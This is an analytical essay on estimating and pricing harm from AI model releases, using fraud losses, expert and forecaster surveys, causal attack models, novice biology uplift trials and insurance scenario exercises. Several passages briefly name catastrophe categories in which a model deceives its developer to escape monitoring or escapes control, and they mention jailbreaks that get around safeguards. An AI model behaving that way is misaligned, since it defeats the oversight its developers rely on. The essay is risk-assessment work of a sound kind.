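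Legal settlements and insurance claims have exact amounts, but neither measures total harm. A settlement reflects legal costs and the chance of losing in court as well as the damage, and its terms may be secret. An insurer pays only for covered losses, up to the policy's limit. Both can also include losses that victims have already reported to the police, so adding the sources together could count the same loss twice.

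Official incident reports will be of limited help in estimating ordinary harm. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. AGORA's text of the law limits these to serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so the summary will not cover everyday fraud.

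### From all AI to one model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical base rates to estimate the harm that would occur without language models, then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. It compares no significant use of AI with full use by every attacker in the scenario. The result is an estimate of the harm from AI as a whole, which still has to be divided among models.

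The FBI's fraud figure shows how much the division matters. Suppose that half of the $893 million would not have been lost without AI, and that criminals used one particular model for a fifth of that half. That model's share is about $89 million. If three-quarters of those criminals would have switched to another available model, its marginal harm falls to about $22 million. If victims report only a fifth of their losses, the model's share rises to about $450 million and its marginal harm to about $110 million. All these fractions are assumptions. A developer's usage logs could help replace some of them with data, but developers of open-weight models have no logs of what people do on their own machines.

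Courts can assign responsibility when causes overlap. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, so each one's marginal harm is zero, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. These rules determine who pays without measuring how much damage a release added.

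### Benefits to other people

A release can also benefit people who neither built the model nor paid for it. If a software company uses the model to fix a flaw, everyone who relies on that software is safer. The calculation should include these benefits, measured against the same baseline as the harm. If a rival's model would arrive six weeks later and serve equally well, only six weeks of benefit count.

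Most reported benefits are not of this kind. IBM says that companies using AI and automation in security cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million on average. That saving goes mainly to the companies themselves and already affects what they will pay for the tools. The external benefit is the protection of their customers, which the figure doesn't isolate. Companies that adopt such tools may also have better security in other ways, which could explain part of the saving.

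Buyers' gains also matter because users may value a release far above what they pay, so a tax equal to its harm could stop a release that benefits society. Suppose users pay $200 million for a model that is worth $500 million to them, the developer spends $100 million, and outsiders suffer $150 million of harm. Society gains $250 million, but the developer's profit before tax is only $100 million, so a tax of $150 million would stop the release. This problem hardly arises with carbon, because a power company can cut emissions ton by ton, and the last ton it emits is worth little more to it than the tax. A release is all or nothing, but a charge that varies with use would reduce the problem, because the developer could drop the least valuable uses and keep the rest.

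### Where ordinary harm ends

California and New York use the same legal definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The current text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

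The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a textbook or another source that isn't a foundation model. Foundation models are the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models, so information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot is not excluded.

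The legal definition's size limits are a reasonable boundary for ordinary harm, but its conditions about causes are not. If human criminals directed a model in a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, the event might fall outside the definition, yet a price would have to include it. The single-incident rule is worth keeping because AI-related fraud that passed $1 billion next year through tens of thousands of separate scams would still be ordinary harm with a usable record.

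The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The choice has little effect on the price as long as the analyst counts each event once, because an event just above the limit costs almost the same as one just below it. A loss of $1 billion is less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, so if the whole world shared it, even a γ of 4 would add only about 0.002% to the expected loss.

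## Catastrophe probabilities from experts, forecasts and a record with no events

If no frontier release so far has caused a catastrophe, an analyst can use that record alone to set a loose upper limit on the probability that a release will cause one.

If every release has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance that n releases pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

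(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The equation therefore becomes n·p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred releases without a catastrophe put the upper bound on its probability at about 3% per release. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million releases, also without a catastrophe.

An analyst can also count years. People have used chatbots widely since late 2022, which gives about four years without a catastrophe. The shortcut is inaccurate when n is this small, but the exact equation puts the bound at 53% a year. Counting releases instead of years adds no evidence, because it only divides the same record more finely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found 344 distinct models on one commercial platform, and 344 releases without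 a catastrophe would put the bound at 0.87% per release. If developers had spread those releases evenly over the four years, there would be 86 a year, which would again put the bound at 53% a year.

Setting a price also requires an average probability, not an upper bound. A standard way to estimate one is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of p as equally likely before the first release. After n releases without a catastrophe, it gives 1/(n + 2) per release, or about 1% when n is 100. Another textbook starting assumption halves that estimate, so the result depends heavily on which assumption is chosen before seeing any data.

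The bound weakens further when each model is more capable than the last. If each of 100 releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the same clean record allows a risk of up to 25% for the latest release, not 3%. If the risk doubles every time, the bound for the latest release is about 86%, however long the record. The safe release of models that could not help anyone grow a virus is poor evidence that a model with that ability is safe. The newest models have also been available for only weeks or months, so there has been little time for harm to occur. Better safeguards would lower the risk, but the record isn't enough to tell whether they outweigh the growth in capability.

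### Surveys of AI researchers

Because the record offers so little evidence, analysts have turned to people's judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked participants one of several questions about extinction. One group of 1,321 was asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 655 people answered the same question with a limit of 100 years, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group of 661 was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

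Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But an analyst who used the median answer would get a catastrophe term twice as high from the question about loss of control as from the broader one.

The researchers also disagreed widely with one another. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they have probably learned from published polls. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

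### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Forecasting tournaments give participants more time than surveys do, and more reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It had four stages and lasted from June to October, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

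In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about an event of the same size, this time asking for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

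| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 panel expects rapid progress to add four percentage points of risk by 2050. That difference is closer to the figure needed to set a price than the total risk is, but it isn't purely an effect of better models. A world of rapid progress would probably also differ in investment, politics and regulation.

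Combining the two scenarios into one forecast requires a probability for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented some answers from an earlier survey as such probabilities, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The panel defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the combined chance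 is lower, but it is still at least 10%, ten times the LEAP panel's 1%.

The definitions may not explain the whole gap. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, for an event with a much lower death toll than the MIT panel considered. An analyst should at least use the same definition of the event for the probability and the size of the loss. Multiplying the MIT panel's 10% by the cost of losing a tenth of humanity would produce a huge price that neither panel's answers support.

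### Forecasts tied to a capability

A forecast is more useful for pricing if it depends on something measurable about a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

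The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, those two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but a developer controls only the protection against jailbreaks. A price based on these estimates would therefore depend heavily on safeguards, including one outside the developer's control.

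Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the panel's own reasoning, its forecast should then have moved to about 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that a different panel of 77 forecasters, surveyed after o3's result, gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two panels may have had different views, or success on the test may matter less than the earlier panel assumed.

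Parry and colleagues surveyed this panel before and after a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to succeed at all three, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The median forecast of outbreak risk then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 of the 65 people who answered again did not change theirs.

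The panel also estimated how the risk would change if a later trial with newer models had a different result. The median estimate of yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. These estimates provide the first half of a damage function because they link a measured capability to a probability. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so nobody knows which estimate applies today without a new trial.

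### Combining the answers

Someone has to choose a rule for combining a panel's answers into a single probability. Five imaginary forecasters who answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%) as the 1,321 researchers. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For five forecasters, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

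| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer changed to 0.001% | Highest answer changed to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.2% | 16.2% | 22.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The choice of averaging rule alone can change the expected catastrophic loss fourfold. One forecaster's 65% accounts for 13 of the 16.2 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to very small answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Some of the researchers answered 0%, so an analyst would have to drop or alter their answers before using the geometric mean.

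When forecasters roughly agree, the rule for combining their estimates hardly matters. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a natural pandemic within a decade at between 10% and 30%. The group took the geometric mean of these probabilities, which was 22%, while the arithmetic mean is 23%. It could also compare its forecast with the historical record of four pandemics in a century, which implies a 33.5% chance per decade.

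AI forecasters have no such record and disagree far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

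The arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities is better justified than the geometric mean for setting a price. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which, averaging the probabilities gives the correct expected loss. The geometric mean is easier to defend when each forecaster has different evidence about the same question. AI forecasters have mostly read the same evidence and disagree about what it means, which favors the arithmetic mean. Newbold and Daigneault faced a similar choice with studies of climate sensitivity. Because the arithmetic mean can depend on a few very high answers, the analyst should also publish the price based on the median probability.

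### From a survey to a price per ton

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) shows how to turn expert opinion into a price. Pindyck distrusted the damage functions in climate models, so he asked experts how likely various economic losses were, without asking what would cause them. He emailed 6,833 researchers who had written highly cited publications on climate change. About 1,000 responded, and he used 534 of the responses.

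Each expert gave the probability that climate change would reduce world output in 50 years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also estimated how fast emissions would grow under existing policies, and what growth rate would bring the chance of a loss of 20% or more close to zero. Pindyck then calculated

average SCC = present value of the output saved / total emissions cut

In his worked example, a hypothetical expert sees a 5% chance of losing a fifth of output and a 4% chance of losing half, along with milder possibilities. Eliminating the two worst outcomes lowers the average loss from about 5% of output to 2.3%, a saving with a present value of $89 trillion. Achieving this requires cutting emissions by 1.1 trillion tons, discounted in the same way as the money, so the average social cost of carbon is $81 per ton of carbon dioxide.

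The full group's actual answers implied a higher SCC of $209 to $295, depending on the probability distribution Pindyck fitted to them. When he kept only experts who were fairly confident in their probabilities, the range fell to $108–$138. When he also trimmed more outliers, it fell to $67–$86. Pindyck summarizes these results as $200 or more for the broad sample and about $80 to $100 for the trimmed, confident one.

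The choice of experts therefore changed the price by a factor of about three, while the choice between a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution changed it by about 40% in the full sample. The confident experts expected similar losses in the most likely case, but usually gave lower probabilities to extreme losses. That could reflect better knowledge, but confidence is not evidence of accuracy. Pindyck lists reasons why the full sample's answers might be too high. A probability can't fall below zero, so errors in small probabilities tend to be upward. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, or may have exaggerated. Other biases may have lowered the answers, and he does not claim to know the net effect.

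An AI version of the survey would ask experts for the probability of losses of several sizes by 2050 if developers add no new safeguards, and how far developers would have to cut back releases to bring the chance of the largest losses close to zero. The average price per release is the expected loss avoided divided by the number of releases given up.

Pindyck chose an average because no expert can judge the effect of one extra ton over a century. Experts would have the same difficulty with one ordinary model release. But releases, unlike tons, are not interchangeable, and an average price would be the same for a small translation model as for the first model able to guide a novice through making a virus. Weighting releases by measured capability would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

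### Who answers and how well they forecast

The people who answer such questions are rarely a random sample of those who know the subject. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organizers of the 2022 tournament recruited experts partly through organizations that work on existential risk. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before the event. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a very similar question.

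Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to use. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without stating a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates have different time horizons and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

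Suspected motives can also affect how people receive an estimate. *AI could make humans extinct say researchers* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's Chartered Insurance Institute, who suggested that the 10% figure "could just be linked to" Anthropic's planned share sale. He offered no evidence. But if a tax depended on such estimates, developers' employees would have a reason to give low estimates, and people who want to stop AI would have a reason to give high ones.

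Track records don't show whether experts or superforecasters are more reliable on catastrophic risk. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. In the laboratory trial, however, superforecasters made better predictions than virologists. Across the tournament as a whole, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate significantly with views about long-run risk.

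Testing the forecasters by waiting for rare events would take centuries. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the second by a factor of only about 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 300 such years, the same number the 3/n rule gives for a probability of 1%.

### One release's share of the risk

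Even a perfect forecast for all AI up to 2100 would not be a price for one release. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-run forecasts into yearly ones by assuming that the risk is the same every year:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Here P is the probability over the whole period and T is its length in years. The LEAP panel's 10% probability by 2100, under rapid progress, is equivalent to about 0.14% a year. The panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply a higher risk at first, about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards.

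If developers release 50 frontier models a year and each contributes equally to the 0.2% annual risk, one release adds 0.004 percentage points, or 1 chance in 25,000. If a rival would release an equivalent model six weeks later, the marginal risk drops to about 1 in 220,000. But if nearly all the year's risk comes from one model with no close rival, that model's marginal risk is about 1 in 500.

These results differ by a factor of more than 400, although they all start from the same forecast. The forecasts of the concerned and skeptical groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. How an analyst divides the risk among releases can therefore matter more than which forecasters the analyst believes.

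A forecast tied to a capability needs fewer assumptions. Parry and colleagues' curve implies that a model that raised novices' success from 5% to 25% would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large outbreak. If an equivalent model would appear six weeks later anyway, the release adds only six weeks of that risk, or about 1 in 2,200. The two main inputs are the model's effect on novices, which a trial can measure, and its lead over rivals, which an analyst can estimate from past releases. The estimate covers only outbreaks, so cyberattacks and loss of control would need their own curves.

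A panel could also answer the pricing question directly, by comparing the risk of catastrophe if a developer releases a named model with stated safeguards to the risk if it withholds the model. Forecasters would then have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, and no track record shows that they can. Causal models are meant to avoid this problem by having forecasters estimate the probabilities of intermediate steps, which happen often enough to test the estimates.

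## Catastrophe probabilities built from scenarios and causal chains

A causal risk model replaces one hard question, how likely a disaster is, with several smaller ones. For harm that people do on purpose, the usual form is

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

An analyst estimates each factor with and without the AI model to find the marginal harm.

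Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 40 ransomware attacks a year. Each attack has to get into a network (30% do), spread through it (50% of those) and lock the files (40% of those), so 6% of attacks succeed. At $500,000 per success, the expected loss is $60 million a year. If a new model raises each of these six inputs by a fifth, the expected loss almost triples, to $179 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates every input by a fifth gets an answer almost three times the correct figure.

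### Steps that depend on one another

Each percentage in that example applies only to groups that passed the earlier stages. Analysts often know only the overall success rate at each stage, and multiplying those rates is correct only if the stages are independent.

Suppose an attack has three stages. A tenth of attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 18% per stage, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.6%. But 7.4% of attacks succeed, so assuming the stages are independent understates the risk by a factor of about 13. An attacker who has passed the first stage has an even chance of being skilled, and is therefore much more likely than average to pass the second.

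The same assumption can overstate how much AI raises the chance of a successful attack. If a model lets unskilled attackers pass each stage half the time, the average success rate at each stage rises to 54%. Multiplying the averages gives a 27-fold rise in the chance of success, from 0.6% to 15.7%, but the true increase is only 2.5-fold, from 7.4% to 18.5%.

Assuming independence also overstates risk when success at one stage makes success at the next less likely. Suppose half of attackers use loud methods, which get in 80% of the time but escape detection 20% of the time, and half use quiet methods, with those percentages reversed. The average success rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 25%, but only 16% of attacks succeed at both stages.

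### From test scores to yearly losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI, contains nine models of this kind, covering attackers from hobbyists to states. The team divides each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' tactics, and asks experts for the chance of passing each stage given success at the previous one. This works if attackers can reach a stage only by passing all the earlier ones and the experts keep that in mind. In the example above with skilled and unskilled attackers, an expert who considered only the previous stage would arrive at 4.5% instead of 7.4%.

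The models use test scores from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor, using one expert's answers at a time, and multiplies the values to produce a range of yearly losses. The result is a damage function that converts an AI model's test score into dollar losses.

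With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by states. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts. Its explanations for the two declines were that AI tools would get in the way of attackers who were already capable. But it also gave narrower ranges than the ones in the baseline, and that lowers an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the cost of an attack, the team's curves have

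average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attack costs between $100,000 and $5 million, most likely $500,000, the average is $1.18 million. Reducing the maximum to $1 million cuts the average to about $517,000. Part of the apparent decline in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The formula also caps every loss, which rules out a fat tail, and the team suggests modeling extreme losses separately.

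For the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Breaking the problem into steps produced agreement about the stages of an attack but not about how many people would try it or how much damage they would do. This is discouraging for estimates of catastrophic risk, because no test of a model measures how many people want to start an epidemic.

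Test scores are also only loosely linked to the risk estimates. Phishing showed the largest increase with October 2025 AI, although neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people. Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger one.

The SaferAI team assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise its estimates. To price a release with safeguards, an analyst would also need to multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past them. If only a tenth of attackers did, the $119 million increase in the ransomware example would fall to roughly $12 million. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The figures are more useful for showing which inputs a price depends on.

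### Trials with people

A trial with human participants can measure the chance of success that an expert would otherwise have to guess. The largest so far is the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 novices randomly assigned to use language models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 limited to the internet. The models had their safety filters turned off.

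The trial had so few successes that its result is compatible with models sharply lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups, but the tasks proved harder than expected. As a result, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

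Other measures were more favorable to the models. Participants who had them were more likely than the others to complete each step monitored, with one exception among the 22, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

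Suppose the yearly chance of an outbreak caused by a novice were 0.1% without language models. Multiplying it by 1.42 would add 0.042 percentage points, but the trial's full range runs from a decrease of 0.026 points to an increase of 0.162 points. Anyone setting a price from this trial alone could not establish that the models added risk.

Applying the average ratio to every task in a chain may also overstate the combined effect. For three tasks, it gives 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the ratio for completing the whole core sequence was only 1.32 in the same statistical analysis. The comparison is rough because a typical task may differ from the three in the sequence.

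Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The models of mid-2025 often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for help. Better models and more practiced users could both raise the success rate. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. This requirement would lower the chance of success both with and without AI, so the ratio between the two success rates may apply to the real world better than the percentages themselves.

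*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who treated those scores as a measure of laboratory skill would more than triple the estimated chance of success, even though the laboratory trial found no clear increase. Laboratory trials are the better basis for a price, but repeating this one for each major release would take at least eight weeks and probably require more participants.

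### Events observed, imagined and unimagined

A causal model covers only the chains of events that its builders thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to cover more. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One group writes detailed stories of possible disasters, which moves events from the third class to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate a yearly frequency and a loss for each story.

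The mathematics begins with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t. They occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

Carpenter and colleagues extend this to a Lévy process, which also allows for gradual change:

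X(t) = αt + σw(t) − J(t)

Here X is society's running balance, so losses reduce it. The first term is a steady trend, the second is random fluctuation around it, and J(t) is the total of the sudden losses. Because the terms are additive, an analyst can study catastrophes separately from gradual harm and then sum the results for different kinds of catastrophe. A price that separates ordinary harm from the catastrophe term also relies on this additivity. The formulas require losses to have a finite average and variance, so they do not solve the problem of fat tails in Weitzman's theorem.

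The paper estimates catastrophic risk as the sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined events. In its comparison, an analyst who relies on history and notices each imagined risk only with probability π underestimates the total by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk.

Suppose history contains one $10 billion disaster in 25 years, an average of $0.4 billion a year. Scenario writers add one event with a 1% yearly chance of costing $100 billion and another with a 0.1% yearly chance of costing $2 trillion. Together these add $3 billion a year in expected losses, which brings the full estimate to $3.4 billion. With π at 0.2, the analyst who relies on history adds only a fifth of that $3 billion to the historical average and arrives at $1 billion.

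This comparison judges accuracy against the underwriters' estimate. The model allows for random errors in their loss estimates, but assumes that these average zero. If the underwriters overstated the imagined risks threefold, the true total would be $1.4 billion. The full estimate would then be $2 billion too high, while the one based mostly on history would be $0.4 billion too low.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious estimates could lead a regulator to block AI without good reason. Partly to prevent this, they want to separate the writers of disaster scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probabilities. A writer tries to make a disaster believable and may then find it hard to call it nearly impossible. If a writer raises the loss in a scenario from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the expected loss stays the same only if the underwriters cut the probability to a tenth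 of its earlier value. In the formal model, separation helps if underwriters get better at judging probability as the disasters get larger. Carpenter and colleagues assume this skill, but there is little evidence that anyone has it.

The framework also assumes risk neutrality and treats catastrophes as independent. Suppose ten attacks each have a 1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in losses. The expected annual loss is $10 billion whether the attacks are independent or always happen together, but if they happen together, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion in a single year. The risk premium would then be much larger, so calculating it requires knowing how the scenarios are connected.

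These estimates cover the total risk from AI, so to price one release, underwriters would have to assess each scenario with and without that model on the market.

### How detail affects the estimates

Underwriters need detail to estimate what a disaster would cost, but detail can distort their sense of how likely it is. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, some professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension more believable by supplying a reason for it.

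Taking a scenario's details literally causes the opposite problem. One of Carpenter and colleagues' example scenarios is a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday. The probability of exactly that event is practically zero, and adding up thousands of such probabilities would still miss most of the risk.

It would be better to estimate the probability of a broad class of events, such as any attack that disables a major cloud provider for more than a day, and to use several detailed scenarios to estimate the loss. If the class has a yearly probability of 1% and three equally likely scenarios cost $20 billion, $50 billion and $200 billion, the expected loss is $0.9 billion a year. Using only the most expensive scenario would give $2 billion. The classes must not overlap, or adding up their expected losses would count some disasters twice.

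### The terrorism insurance data call

The Atlanta bomb scenario comes from a US Treasury exercise. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Each year, in a request for information known as a "data call," the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The first call was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016). According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

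In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and report their losses in six categories, including the amounts they and the government would pay. In an earlier scenario involving an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

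Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that the scenarios would reveal countermeasures even if the loss estimates were poor, and that repeating the exercise would build skills in both government and industry. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off other catastrophes. But they argue that an epidemic or a cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved, would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate.

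That answer is persuasive for the size of losses, but the data call is a poor precedent for estimating probabilities because the Treasury asks mainly about losses, as *Dark Speculation* itself notes. The 2026 proposal says that underwriting would discourage exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. Underwriting can't do that if nobody asks the underwriters how plausible the disasters are. An AI data call would need to collect estimates of frequency too, and the terrorism program provides no record of how well insurers make them.

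Even the loss figures are less informative for AI than for a bomb. For a bomb, an insurer can look up every building it covers near a street corner in Atlanta. Each insurer reports only its own losses, so the total combines hundreds of partial estimates and omits uninsured losses, which would be much of the damage in an epidemic or a long power failure. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, told the Treasury that the terrorism program was not designed for cyber risk and that terrorism probably accounts for a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure.

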